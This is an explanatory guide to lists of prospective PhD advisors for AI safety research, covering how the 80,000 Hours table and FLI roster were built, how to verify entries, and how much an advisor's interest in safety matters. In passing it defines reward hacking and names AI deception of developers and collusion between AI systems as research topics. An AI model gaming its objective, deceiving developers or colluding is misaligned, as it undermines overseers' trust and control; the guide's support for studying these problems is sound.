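# Lists of PhD advisors open to AI safety research, and how applicants can use them

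## What the lists are and how they were made

A PhD is an apprenticeship in which a student spends several years, commonly four to six, doing original research under a professor, called the advisor in American universities and the supervisor in British ones. The advisor influences almost everything that determines how the PhD goes, including the topic, how much attention the student gets, often the funding, and the reference letter at the end. The nonprofit Effective Thesis, in *Finding the right PhD supervisor*, tells applicants to ask a professor's current and former students about these things before they commit. In the United States, students often spend a year or two in a programme before choosing an advisor, while elsewhere they may have to name one in their application. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *AI safety technical research*, warns that a student's quality of life and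 how much they learn both depend on the advisor, and that applicants struggle to judge this in advance.

Applicants who want to work on AI safety also need to find a professor who welcomes a thesis on the subject. AI safety is research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and it includes alignment, which is getting those systems to do what their designers intend. Department websites seldom show which professors welcome this research, because universities use the word "safety" for many things. The list of prospective advisors on the University of Edinburgh's *Trustworthiness, ethics, safety, security and privacy* page includes a professor of cryptography and blockchain systems and another of quantum programming. On the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People* page, postdoctoral researchers list their subjects as risk assessment of autonomous systems or teaching robots to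 work safely with humans, while a master's student lists alignment.

Relevant work can also lack the label. According to 80,000 Hours, academics study interpretability (working out how a model produces its outputs), adversarial examples (inputs built to fool a model) and backdoor learning (the study of hidden triggers in a model) without mentioning catastrophe. Some professors notice the connection late, and applicants would struggle to identify them before then. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in a testimonial for Arkose, a nonprofit that advised researchers entering the field, that he first realised how closely his research vision resembled that of the alignment community and then had to learn "that community's distinct culture".

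Lists of possible advisors are meant to shorten this search. The two main ones are a table from 80,000 Hours (the supervisor table) and the faculty section of a Future of Life Institute web page (the FLI roster). The FLI roster is an opt-in list, meaning that its members applied to be on it. The supervisor table appears to be a curated list, meaning that a compiler chose the names and may not have asked the people named.

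### The supervisor table

80,000 Hours' *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety* is an online table of 58 names, each with a university, a link to a profile and a research area. A 59th row contains an invitation to give feedback through a form on 80,000 Hours' account. 80,000 Hours does not state in the table who compiled it, when, by what criteria, or whether anyone asked the professors. The organisation also does little to advertise the table, omitting it from the PhD advice in its career review of technical safety research and from *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?*, a list of 67 resources dated June 2025 that includes two other guides to PhDs. The table was probably in circulation by late 2024, when a commenter on the post *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* recommended another database "in addition to the 80K list".

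The table's own contents show where much of it came from. In October 2021 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited researchers to apply for up to $1 million each for alignment projects. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* set out four research directions:

- Measuring and forecasting risks covers failures such as reward hacking, in which a system does well by its formal objective in a way nobody intended.
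- Techniques for enhancing human feedback are ways to give a system good training signals on tasks that people find difficult or expensive to judge.
- Interpretability, in this call, meant a mechanistic understanding of neural networks.
- Truthful and honest AI means systems that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe.

abergal (2021), in *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, posted the call on the forum LessWrong on 28 October 2021 under the same four headings. They are also the names of four of the supervisor table's seven groups.

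Open Philanthropy names 23 recipients on its grant page, and all 23 appear in the supervisor table, each in the corresponding group.

| Group in the supervisor table | Names | Of whom Open Philanthropy grantees |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 11 | 5 |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | 4 | 2 |
| Techniques for enhancing human feedback | 7 | 7 |
| Truthful and honest AI | 13 | 8 |
| ML (machine learning) security | 4 | 0 |
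| Multi-agent alignment | 2 | 0 |
| Other / across areas | 17 | 1 |
| Total | 58 | 23 |

The two pages also share errors. On both, the Stanford professor Tatsunori Hashimoto's surname is misspelled "Hashimo", and the Allen Institute for AI is called the "Allen Institute of AI". That institute is a research nonprofit, not a university, so its researcher Peter Clark fits better in a list of grantees than in a table of PhD advisors. The four shared groups also follow the order of the grant page rather than that of the original call.

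The supervisor table's compiler almost certainly started from the grant page and added to it. An earlier copy of that page, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, gives the award date as April 2022. It lacks three of the 23 (Surya Ganguli, Daniel Kang and David Krueger) and includes four recipients with no institution beside their names. The table includes the three and omits the four, as the later version does, so the compiler probably worked from the later version. The compiler also did some checking, since the grant page lists Colin Raffel at the University of North Carolina and the table lists him at Toronto.

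This history gives applicants better evidence for some entries than for others. Open Philanthropy required each proposal to explain how the project would help avoid specific alignment failures, or otherwise make it less likely that power-seeking AI systems would deprive humanity of most of its influence over the future. Each grantee has therefore argued at least once, with a large sum at stake, that their work bears on that danger. The grant doesn't show whether their interest outlasted the funding, which ran for at most two years, or whether it extends to taking on a student. The table comes with no comparable record for the other 35 names, and an entry may be only the compiler's guess from someone's publications. The guess may well be good, since the 35 include Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, who have argued publicly for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

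The same caution applies to the groupings. Russell is best known in this field for proposing machines that remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour, but he is listed under "truthful and honest AI". An applicant who reads only the group closest to their topic will miss relevant advisors.

### The FLI roster

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that campaigns and funds research on large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. In November 2026, its *AI Existential Safety Community* web page listed 64 faculty members, each with a clickable profile. A separate section below lists "AI researchers", many of them PhD students, and is not directly useful for finding an advisor. The faculty section has nearly doubled since April 2024, when it had 34 people. All 34 are still there, so listings do not seem to expire after a fixed time.

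"AI existential safety" is narrower than AI safety. FLI uses the term for research aimed at AI catastrophes that would permanently curtail humanity's potential, most clearly through extinction. Work on bias in hiring software or the crash rate of self-driving cars doesn't qualify unless it also bears on such a catastrophe. FLI describes the roster more loosely, as a group of researchers keen to keep AI safe and beneficial even if it comes to exceed human ability at essentially all tasks. A professor could sincerely share that aim while doing research that falls well outside the stricter definition.

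Professors apply to join the Future of Life Institute's roster. The institute reviews applications three times a year and publishes the research interests and academic contact details of everyone it accepts. It says the roster is meant to connect existing researchers and encourage newcomers, who can see from the profiles what there is to work on. It also tells applicants for its Vitalik Buterin Fellowships to use the roster to find a faculty mentor, though it has since paused the PhD strand of the program. The application page gives no standard for admission, so outsiders cannot tell how much work in the field a professor must have done to be accepted.

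Earlier applicants depended on a few shared spreadsheets that were hard to find and didn't show which problems a researcher cared about, or whether the researcher wanted to be known for safety work. Public profiles submitted by the researchers themselves address these problems. The community also gives AI safety some standing among academics who might doubt that it is respectable or tractable, and helps members who live far from the few cities where safety researchers gather to find collaborators.

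An application shows that a professor is willing to be named, but it may also reflect interest in the funding FLI offers members. The first benefit on the membership page is "Free students & postdocs", meaning funding for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers through the Buterin fellowships. On the roster, FLI addresses its invitation to professors "interested in free funding". Members can also apply for travel support, which in 2025 was up to $3,000 a year for visits to other members or events on AI existential safety, provided they had no other money for the trip. The travel support is too small to sway many professors, but a PhD student is among the larger costs of a research group, so a professor with a mild interest in safety might reasonably apply just for the student funding. The roster doesn't distinguish these members from the committed ones. Still, even the mildly interested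 have agreed to be approached by students who care about catastrophic risk, which is very useful to an applicant.

Being on the roster also does not mean that someone is allowed to supervise a PhD. Its faculty section includes a senior researcher at Oxford, a lecturer at a German observatory and a visiting professor at a law school. Universities have different rules on who may be a main advisor, as Effective Thesis points out, and someone who is not eligible may still be willing to be a second advisor.

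The main weakness of an opt-in list is its omissions. The supervisor table includes Bengio, David Bau of Northeastern University and Yarin Gal of Oxford, but none of them is on the FLI roster. A professor may be missing because they have never heard of the community, don't need the money, or dislike FLI's campaigning, so their absence doesn't show that they would turn away a safety student. A curated list can include such people, but it records a third party's opinion of them.

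### Older, smaller and newer lists

Several other lists have circulated, most of them brief. In 2021 the organisation AI Safety Support held a written panel on graduate study, *AI safety applying to graduate studies*, which included an explicitly incomplete list of schools. One panellist, Pablo, described working at a university "where no one really knows about AI safety" and told readers to look for an advisor open to new topics. A list of schools cannot identify such advisors. A "next steps" handout for an introductory alignment course is even shorter, naming one research centre, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and six professors. It refers readers to the FLI roster for more.

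*Lots of links*, AI Safety Support's links page, which Linsefors last updated in December 2024, points to a list of mostly academic safety professionals as a place to look for advisors. Linsefors notes that many more academics are interested in safety than appear in its directory of research organisations, but AI Safety Support will not list particular people publicly and asks readers to get in touch instead. This policy protects professors who never asked for the attention, but it means applicants depend on a private reply.

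Effective Thesis staff compiled the *Potential supervisors database* with contributions from students and others. The database is password-protected, and students who apply for access also get guidelines on how to contact the supervisors. Effective Thesis asks users to report advisors with whom they had a good experience, so some entries may be based on a student's testimony, which neither of the two main lists offers. The database covers all the research directions that Effective Thesis recommends. According to its *Recommended Research Directions*, these range from AI safety to biosecurity, animal welfare and global health, so much of the database will be irrelevant to a machine learning applicant.

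Arkose built the list that came closest to showing applicants who had a place to offer. Its database of AI safety professionals could be filtered by institution and role, and included a page of professors with open positions, last updated in May 2025. The nonprofit announced its closure later that year in *Arkose is closing*. Openings change with every admissions cycle, so this information would go out of date fastest once nobody maintained it. Research centres sometimes publish openings themselves. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* page listed Emma Pierson of Berkeley as taking PhD students in autumn 2025, with a request that people applying in 2024 mention her by name.

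The newest large source of names is the list of grantees from the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute announced the first 60 grantees after receiving more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed each submission for relevance and feasibility, and put 101 through to full proposals and expert review. Anyone can pick out the professors on this list and see what they proposed, as the supervisor table's compiler seems to have done with Open Philanthropy's. Both lists offer the same kind of evidence, a reviewed promise to do alignment work in exchange for funding, but this one is more recent. There are also smaller matching schemes, such as one run by the student group behind AISIG's *Research Hub*, which pairs students with volunteer researchers for single projects rather than doctorates.

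### Where the lists are thin

Most people on both main lists are in the United States, Canada or Britain. Of the 58 people in the supervisor table, 38 are at institutions in the United States, six in Canada and six in Britain. The remaining eight are in Israel, Switzerland, Belgium, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Australia. The FLI roster has 36 members in the United States, six in Canada, 11 in Britain, seven in continental Europe and four in Australia. Neither list contains anyone at a university in Africa, Latin America, or Asia east of Israel.

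The lists' geographic concentration partly reflects the field and partly reflects how the lists were made. A compiler who starts from a Californian funder's grantees finds people who had heard of the grant, and an English-language community with three admission rounds a year draws on people who already know FLI. The UK AI Security Institute has had applicants from 42 countries, which suggests that interest is more geographically widespread than either list shows.

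The lists are skewed more strongly by subject. Four of the table's seven groups come from a call for projects on deep learning, and none of the seven is for governance, law or ethics. The philosopher Ben Levinstein, at the University of Illinois, appears under "other / across areas", so an applicant in philosophy would have to recognise his name to find him. The FLI roster is a little broader. Federico Faroldi at Pavia is a professor of ethics, law and AI, Michele Neitz is at the University of San Francisco's law school, and Karina Vold at Toronto and Steve Petersen at Niagara are philosophers. These few people, spread across three subjects and three countries, are not enough to build a set of applications on.

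*Any philosophy PhD recommendations for students interested* explains that a student of epistemology or ethics can consult tutors, job placement records and the Philosophical Gourmet Report, which ranks departments by specialism. There was no such ranking for alignment, and the author's tutors worked mostly on classic problems in epistemology. Effective Thesis's wider database may help here, as may the list of UK grantees, whose projects extend to economics and cognitive science. Beyond those, applicants have to read recent papers and dissertations on their question, note whose work is good, and find out where those researchers teach.

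## Checking the names and making a shortlist

An applicant can do most of the work of choosing advisors before sending any email. The first step is to merge the two main lists, the 80,000 Hours supervisor table and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) roster, into one spreadsheet with a row for each professor. Matching entries by surname and university is safest because first names vary between the lists. For example, Philip Torr of Oxford has an extra "l" in the 80,000 Hours table, and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley has a middle name on the FLI roster. The merged list has 103 professors, with 19 on both lists, 39 only in the 80,000 Hours table and 45 only on the FLI roster.

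The merged sheet shows which universities have several possible advisors. The supervisor table lists only Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon, but the roster adds Andrew Ilyas, Aran Nayebi and Niloofar Mireshghallah. Berkeley and Oxford have five names each. Such universities are safer because a student can turn to someone else if an advisor leaves, provided the people listed are still there. Cambridge has three people listed, but two of them, David Krueger and Samuel Albanie, now work elsewhere.

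Nineteen people appear on both lists, but this is only modest extra evidence in their favor. Each has applied to FLI, and someone at 80,000 Hours also seems to have thought their work relevant. However, both lists draw on the same circle of researchers, funders and nonprofits, and the table's compiler may even have taken names from the roster. Both lists can also be wrong about the same person, as they are about Krueger. Keeping only these 19 would also cut some subjects much more than others. It would leave three of the table's four machine learning security researchers but only one of its 11 interpretability researchers.

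### Five questions for each entry

Five questions settle whether an entry is worth pursuing, and each has a page that is likely to answer it.

1. Does the professor still work at the listed university? Their own homepage is the best place to look, followed by the staff page of whichever employer it names.
2. Can they supervise a PhD there? Some departments publish a list of eligible advisors. Elsewhere the graduate admissions office can answer.
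3. Are they taking students for the coming year? Professors who announce this usually do so in a section of their homepage for prospective students.
4. What have they and their students published on safety in the last two years? The homepage or a bibliographic database will have a list of papers.
5. Is the topic close to the applicant's own? The professor's current research statement and the abstracts of their latest papers are the best guide.

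The first three questions take a few minutes per person and eliminate many names, so it makes sense to ask them about everyone before reading any papers.

NYU's *PhD Advisors* is a good example of a page for the second question. It gives each advisor's post, research areas and contact details, and notes when someone is on leave. But the version that records a professor's leave for 2025–26 omits Greg Durrett, who joined NYU in autumn 2025 and takes PhD students there. An applicant who finds a name missing should therefore check the professor's own site before ruling them out.

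When the supervisor table lists someone under a research institute, an applicant needs to find out which university that person can supervise at, because many institutes share their staff with a university that awards the degrees. For example, the table lists Sheila McIlraith under the Vector Institute in Toronto.

For the fourth question, an applicant can look at each paper's author list as well as its title. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is often the head of the group. Several recent safety papers with a student as first author and the professor as last are good evidence that students in the group work on safety. A professor who also works at a company may have published mainly with colleagues there, and those papers are much weaker evidence of what a student would do.

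The supervisor table's groupings help little with the fifth question. The table puts Steinhardt, like Russell, under "truthful and honest AI", but his areas on the *Jacob Steinhardt* page from MATS, a training programme that pairs junior safety researchers with mentors, include interpretability, forecasting, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. The FLI profiles are more helpful because members explain in their own words why they care about existential safety and which of their research interests relate to it. In Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger*, Krueger writes that technical research is "unlikely to play a decisive" role in what he considers a problem of global coordination. That answer could be very useful to a student who hopes to work on governance alongside machine learning, even though the profile lists the wrong employer for him.

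### Ten entries checked

The ten entries below are a worked example. They were chosen because they looked doubtful, so their failure rate can't be used to estimate the rate for the other 93. "Both" means the professor is on both lists.

| Professor | Listed at | Position found | Date of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roger Grosse | Toronto (both) | Toronto; also Anthropic | September 2025 | Entry correct; taking students at that date |
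| Jacob Steinhardt | Berkeley (both) | Berkeley; also Transluce | Undated | Entry correct; intake unknown |
| David Krueger | Cambridge (both) | Montreal | November 2026 | Moved; intake unknown |
| Mohit Iyyer | UMass Amherst (table) | Maryland | July 2025 | Moved; intake unknown |
| Greg Durrett | Texas at Austin (table) | NYU | 2026 | Moved; taking students |
| Samuel Bowman | NYU (both) | On leave at Anthropic | 2025–26 | No new students during leave |
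| Anca Dragan | Berkeley (both) | On leave at Google DeepMind | Undated | Probably no places |
| Samuel Albanie | Cambridge (roster) | Google DeepMind | Undated | Left the university |
| Daniel Murfet | Melbourne (table) | Timaeus | 2025 or later | Left academia |
| Peter Clark | Allen Institute for AI (table) | Same institute | 2026 | No PhD programme |

Half of the ten are still possible advisors, but of these, only Grosse and Steinhardt are at the university listed. Grosse is the only one of the ten who has a correct entry and has announced that he is taking students.

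Three of the entries fail only because the professor has changed university. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* lists Krueger as an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and a member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He moved in 2024, but his FLI profile still listed him at Cambridge in August 2026, so an applicant who relied on the lists would have applied to the wrong country. On Manifund's *David Krueger* page, he also describes himself as chief executive of Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to inform the public about AI risk. None of these pages shows whether he has room for new students.

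Iyyer's move to the University of Maryland matters less than it might, because much of his group went with him. Five of his graduate students moved too, according to *Former CLIP Graduate Student Returns as Faculty Member* (2025), from the university's computing institute, UMIACS. How well his research fits is harder to judge. The supervisor table lists him under "techniques for enhancing human feedback", but in *mohit iyyer* he describes his interests as long-form text generation and its evaluation, tools for creative writing, and detectors of AI-written text that are hard to evade. The detectors could suit a student concerned about misuse. A student who wants to study how AI systems come to pursue unintended goals would need to find more relevant work among his recent papers.

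Greg Durrett notes his move to NYU on his old Texas page, and he says on his NYU page that he takes students from both the computer science department and the Center for Data Science. The Center's page on him lists his group's current focus as reasoning about knowledge in text and verifying that generated output is correct. This fits the table's heading better than Iyyer's work does, since people who judge an AI system's answers need a way to tell whether they are right.

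Companies account for three of the other failures. AI companies hire for the same expertise that gets a professor onto these lists, so entries for well-known safety researchers may go out of date especially fast. According to MATS's *Samuel Albanie*, Albanie is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, where he works on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people struggle to judge.

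Leave is harder to spot than a resignation because the professor keeps the university title. Bowman writes on his homepage that he works on technical safety at Anthropic and is on long-term leave from NYU. On an older university page, he wrote that he would keep advising research at NYU during his leave but would not accept new students. Recent papers with NYU students would therefore not show that he is taking new ones. NYU lists his leave only for 2025–26, so an applicant for 2027 should check whether he has extended it.

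Dragan's leave is even easier to miss. The Center for Human-Compatible AI introduces her as an associate professor who runs a robotics lab at Berkeley, but in a speaker biography on the conference site Underline, she describes herself as on leave to lead safety work at Google DeepMind. She does very well on the fourth question, because CSAuthors' *Anca D. Dragan* page lists 2025 papers on technical AGI safety and on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning. An applicant who started with publications might put her at the top of a shortlist and find out about the leave much later.

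A second job does not always rule someone out. Grosse is on Anthropic's alignment team as well as the Toronto faculty, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse*, but he wrote on the University of Toronto's *Graduate Students* page, "I am taking new grad students." The copy of the page is from September 2025, a full admissions cycle ago, so it needs checking again. Steinhardt is also both a professor and chief executive of the nonprofit research lab Transluce. MATS lists him as an assistant professor at Berkeley, while Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* lists him as an associate professor, which suggests that the MATS profile is older. Neither profile indicates whether he is taking students. He should stay on the sheet with that question marked as open, since many professors never post an answer.

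The last two entries fail for other reasons. Murfet, a mathematician, left academia in early 2025 to direct research at the safety organisation Timaeus, as he explains in MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*. Clark is still with the same employer, but it has no PhD programme, and GeekWire reported in 2026 that he was becoming its interim chief executive. His recent work is also not closely related to safety. In *Peter Clark*, he describes leading a team that builds AI agents for scientific discovery.

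### Finding people on neither list

Checking removes names, and an applicant with a narrow topic may have few left. Recent papers are the most direct source of more names. The applicant can choose a few safety papers close to their interests, note every author with a university address, and check the professors among them using the same five questions. Papers by someone who is unavailable work just as well. Dragan may not be taking students, but her co-authors on the paper about monitoring a model's reasoning may be.

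Much relevant work lacks the "safety" label, so searching for particular problems, such as interpretability, works better than searching for the word itself. The missing label also makes the fourth question harder, because the applicant must judge whether a paper bears on serious risks its authors never mention. 80,000 Hours advises thinking carefully about how, or whether, a piece of research would reduce those risks. It also warns against dismissing work after a quick skim, since people in the field disagree strongly about what will help.

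Grant announcements can include people whom a search of machine learning papers would miss. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* names recipients from the Alignment Project, including the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are on neither of the two main lists. They study how rules, incentives and access to information could keep AI systems under control, including what a system should remember or deliberately forget. A student who wants to work with them would probably apply for a PhD in economics, which has different entry requirements from one in computer science. In another project, Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who is in the supervisor table, and his colleague Eva Silverstein, who is on neither list, are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

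Some grants go to organisations that cannot award a PhD, such as LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, so grantees need the same checks as anyone else. The institute planned to open another round in summer 2026, which should produce more names. The philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences also publishes a page for each grantee of its Science of Trustworthy AI programme. These pages also contain mistakes. For example, *David Krueger* names his current institute correctly but places it in the United States.

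Applicants who admire a recent PhD thesis on safety can look up who advised it. They can also check professors' lists of former students to see who now has their own group. Three of Durrett's former students are assistant professors: Xi Ye and Jocelyn Chen at Alberta, and Tanya Goyal at Cornell. The newer version of Iyyer's homepage lists a former student, Tu Vu, at Virginia Tech and a former postdoctoral researcher, Marzena Karpinska, at Simon Fraser. None of the five is on either main list. New professors often need students, so they are worth checking, but having trained with a listed advisor is no evidence that they work on safety themselves.

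### What goes on the shortlist

A finished shortlist has a row for each professor who has passed the checks or has only a question or two outstanding. The row should contain:

- the university, department and degree programme to apply to, with its deadline
- whether the professor is taking students, with a link to the evidence and the date of the page
- two or three recent papers, including at least one led by a student
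- a sentence on how the professor's current work connects with the applicant's topic
- the names of a few current or former students to interview later
- anything the web pages left unanswered.

Sorting the rows by programme shows where one application could reach several professors. At NYU, for example, Durrett and He He both advise PhD students, and He He is on both main lists. Sorting also shows which programmes have only one professor on the shortlist, whose departure would leave the applicant with no reason to go. Applicants need to recheck where each professor works and whether they have openings just before the deadline, because a professor can go on leave after the list is made.

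## How much an advisor's sympathy to safety matters

A shortlist often leaves an applicant choosing between a strong researcher who works on something else and a less distinguished one who works on AI safety. People who give career advice in the field disagree about which to prefer, partly because they mean different things by a sympathetic advisor:

- An advisor who permits safety work lets a student spend time on it, but may have little to contribute.
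- An advisor who is keen on it wants to supervise it, and will read drafts and think about the problem even without having published on the subject.
- An advisor who does safety research has projects that a student can join and opinions about which problems matter.

Professors who do safety research don't necessarily give students more freedom to choose safety topics than other professors do. Some safety researchers want all their students to work on the same agenda, while a hands-off professor in another area may let a student work on almost anything. Rachel Freedman, a PhD student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, told AI Safety Support's 2021 panel that students there had a lot of freedom to set their own agendas, but applicants can't assume every safety group allows this.

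### What different people ask of an advisor

In *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, Adam Gleave (2020) asks little more of an advisor than permission to work on safety. He wrote the guide as a PhD student at Berkeley who had helped with admissions, and he tells applicants to give the quality of a programme more weight than the freedom to pursue topics they consider important. Students often change topic once they know the field better, and only the top universities have professors across the whole range of AI research, so going to a weaker university for one professor commits a student to one subject. Students also learn a lot from each other, and in fast-moving areas published papers lag behind what the top groups know. Gleave still strongly encourages students to work on safety at least part-time. He thinks most advisors will allow this, especially later in the PhD, but recommends checking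 beforehand.

Stephen Casper, another of the PhD students on the 2021 panel, thought applicants could give too much priority to finding an advisor who works explicitly on safety. He argued that most researchers who study deep networks or AI policy are trying to make these systems work better for people, and that their papers differ from safety papers mainly in framing and emphasis. His argument is more convincing for a student interested in interpretability than for one who wants to study whether an AI system might deceive its developers, because a professor who finds that danger far-fetched may object to the topic itself, however it is framed.

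Pablo Moreno, the panellist whose university had almost nobody who knew about AI safety, also prioritised having a good advisor, who can prevent burnout. But he recommended looking for one who would let a student attend safety camps and conferences. If there was little chance to work on safety directly, he suggested an advisor who could teach skills useful for it later, such as reinforcement learning.

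A more demanding view is that the advisor should be excited to supervise work relevant to alignment, because a PhD takes a long time and powerful AI may arrive soon. The advisor doesn't have to work on alignment themselves. Most of the best researchers don't, so the best available mentor may well be outside the field.

Charlie Rogers-Smith (2022), in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, gives a reason to think that an advisor's permission to work on safety is not enough. He advises students doing research projects before a PhD to choose a topic that interests their supervisor, because they will get more feedback, and not to worry about whether it helps with alignment. A PhD student who works on safety under an indifferent professor may get less feedback, possibly for years. For the PhD itself, though, Rogers-Smith does care about the topic, and thinks a PhD is a much better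 option if the work can be useful for alignment, either directly or as preparation.

Rohin Shah writes in his career *FAQ* for alignment researchers (2021) that research leads, who choose and direct projects, typically have PhDs because research skills are hard to learn elsewhere. That is a reason to choose the advisor who teaches research best. But new students seldom judge projects better than their professors do, so deferring at first is usually wise. If the professor has no interest in safety, this will mean spending the early years on other topics.

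In *How to do a PhD in AI safety*, Lewis Hammond tells students to develop a research agenda that differs from their advisor's, but also to draw on the advisor's strengths. A student can do both by choosing the problem and relying on the advisor for methods. For example, an expert in game theory could help a student study collusion between AI systems without sharing the student's worry about it. Hammond also wants the agenda to explain how the research would help reduce existential risks from AI. An advisor who merely permits safety work may be unable to judge that explanation.

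Gleave gives this gap more attention in a later essay with Ortega and McGowan, *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, which was online by May 2024. They argue that a PhD is excellent training in predicting how a project will turn out and getting ideas to work, but does very little to teach students whether the result would matter for safety, unless other people in the programme care about alignment. They suggest asking how good the advisor is as a researcher and mentor, how interested the advisor is in safety, and how much flexibility students have to choose projects. None of these questions requires the advisor to do safety research.

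### What happened to some students

Alex Turner began his PhD at Oregon State University under an advisor who disagreed with him about the importance of preparing safety measures for more advanced AI. In *Swimming Upstream*, written during his second year, Turner says he suspected that the advisor would not support a change of research area. Leaving the advisor would mean giving up a paid research position with no promise of funding after the summer, and he feared having to end his studies or take on serious debt. He found another advisor who let him work on safety, and he finished in 2022, six years after he started. He also chose thesis committee members who seemed likely to be receptive to longer-term concerns.

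Permission didn't ensure that Turner chose the right problems. He later thought he had stayed too long with comfortable, well-defined ones and should have dropped some lines of research much earlier. In 2019 Daniel Filan, a fellow researcher, recommended that he put together a complete picture of the alignment problem, but Turner felt unready and kept to narrower work. He recognised the mistake in 2022, after Quintin Pope, another PhD student, brought him a new line of thinking about alignment. Both prompts came from peers rather than an advisor.

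Pope himself started with work that was only loosely related to alignment. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, he was particularly interested in alignment and enrolled in 2019 because of the university's AI research and record of consistent funding. He first worked with Xiaoli Fern on ways to understand and troubleshoot a language model that classifies text. This work was close to interpretability, and he clearly stayed interested in alignment.

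Dylan Hadfield-Menell was working on robotics at Berkeley when, towards the end of his first year, his advisor returned from a sabbatical and started talking about existential risk and about aligning AI with human values, which became the focus of Hadfield-Menell's PhD. His case supports Gleave's point about choosing a strong department where interests can change.

Gleave's own experience was good. In a forum discussion of his essay, he describes having almost complete control over his time and an advisor who wanted high-quality research, not just publications. But he was at Berkeley, where many people work on safety, so his case shows little about how such freedom works out for a student with no colleagues in the field.

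All of these people ended up working on alignment. Students whose advisors talked them out of it, or who lost interest after years on another subject, are much less likely to write about how they entered the field, so these accounts can't show how often an unsympathetic advisor ends a student's interest. Gleave says most people he has seen study under flawed advisors became fine researchers, but he recognises a similar problem there, because PhD programmes select able students who might have done well anyway.

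### Learning to judge what matters

Some research skills clearly carry over from other topics. Gleave's examples are comparing a method against a baseline, repeating an experiment with different random starting values, and reporting how uncertain the results are. He says a PhD will teach these even without an outstanding advisor, and that they are often missing from safety research by people with neither a PhD nor close mentoring.

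A commenter argued that almost any other job would be better preparation than a PhD under someone who doesn't produce clear, honest work. In reply, Gleave agreed that applicants should look for honest advisors and avoid groups that ignore fraud or put publishing above everything else. But he pointed out that students also learn from classes, labmates, postdocs and peer review.

In 2020, Gleave called it contentious whether expertise in machine learning prepares someone for safety research. He argued that if transformative AI (AI that changes society profoundly) comes soon, it will probably be closely connected to current techniques, so expertise in them will be very useful. If it comes much later, general competence as a researcher matters more. In either case, a student could learn a lot from an excellent mentor outside safety.

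Gleave and colleagues attribute a mentor's value to fast feedback. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced researcher can often tell at once how promising it is, so a student who proposes an idea every week gets feedback weekly instead of twice a year. An advisor who knows nothing about safety can give this quick feedback on whether an idea will work, but not on whether success would reduce any risk.

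Other people can fill the gap. Gleave and colleagues recommend attending safety conferences, interning with safety teams, and working from one of the field's hubs, which are mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. They also suggest asking safety researchers how a project would help, and asking other AI researchers whether it is feasible and technically interesting. An advisor outside safety can already judge feasibility and technical interest. Collaborators don't always have to be nearby, since Casper had written two papers with a co-author he had never met.

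Getting enough of these people's time is difficult. Gleave and colleagues estimate that most independent researchers need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, and say that comments on a document every three months are unlikely to be enough. If a PhD student needs the same amount of help with safety judgement, an annual conference won't provide it. A summer internship could, but only for the summer, unless it leads to a lasting collaboration. In 2020, Gleave thought the AI Safety Camp, which forms teams around projects proposed by mentors, was a good option for PhD students who wanted to move towards safety, but he found its mentoring fairly hands-off.

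Outside mentors may also have different priorities from the student's department. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a community that trains, funds and publishes its own researchers, partly because writing academic papers seems too slow to people who expect human-level AI soon. A PhD student usually needs those papers. An advisor who is keen on safety can help make a useful project publishable, whereas an advisor who merely permits safety work may treat the project as a distraction from the thesis.

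Another question is whether safety work done during the PhD matters in itself. Gleave noted in 2020 that three to six years is long enough to do useful research, but that students are much more productive near the end, so learning might deserve priority. Hammond told the panel that he knew a number of people who were strongly interested in safety but were using their PhDs to build skills for later. These people may never switch to safety. Rogers-Smith worries about this among people who build skills in industry, because they can easily persuade themselves that their current work is helping. A student who has spent five years building a reputation in another subject could do the same.

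### Short forecasts

Training first and contributing later depends on having enough time after the training. Gleave and colleagues estimate that becoming a research lead takes around five years, and say this path looks unattractive to someone who expects transformative AI within five years. Someone who expects it in ten years would still have about five years in which to contribute.

That calculation assumes AI arrives at the end of the ten years. If it is instead equally likely to arrive at any point in those years, it has a 50% chance of arriving during a five-year PhD, on average halfway through. Otherwise, the student finishes and has an average of two and a half years left. Overall, the student can expect 3.75 years of research during the PhD and only 1.25 afterwards, so what the advisor lets the student do during the PhD matters much more than in the earlier calculation.

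Some forecasts are shorter still. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless AI development was deliberately and substantially slowed. Someone applying this winter would normally start in autumn 2027. If the forecast is right, even the first year of a PhD may come too late to affect how that AI is built, and the case for starting a PhD is weak. An applicant who thinks the forecast could easily be wrong by a few years should still give extra weight to what they could do in their first year.

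This favours advisors who already do safety research, because a new student can join a project immediately. Under other advisors, students often have to wait. Gleave expected advisors to be more flexible later in the PhD. He and his colleagues suggest that students first improve their technical skills, working on other people's ideas and non-safety projects if necessary, and move to their own ideas after a year or two. This makes sense for someone with ten years, but on a short forecast it could use up most of the time available.

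80,000 Hours argues that a person's fit for a particular PhD probably matters more than when transformative AI arrives. The roles open to someone vary widely in how much good they could do and how well they suit that person. A PhD can also produce useful work, and a student can leave fairly easily if they learn that transformative AI is closer than expected.

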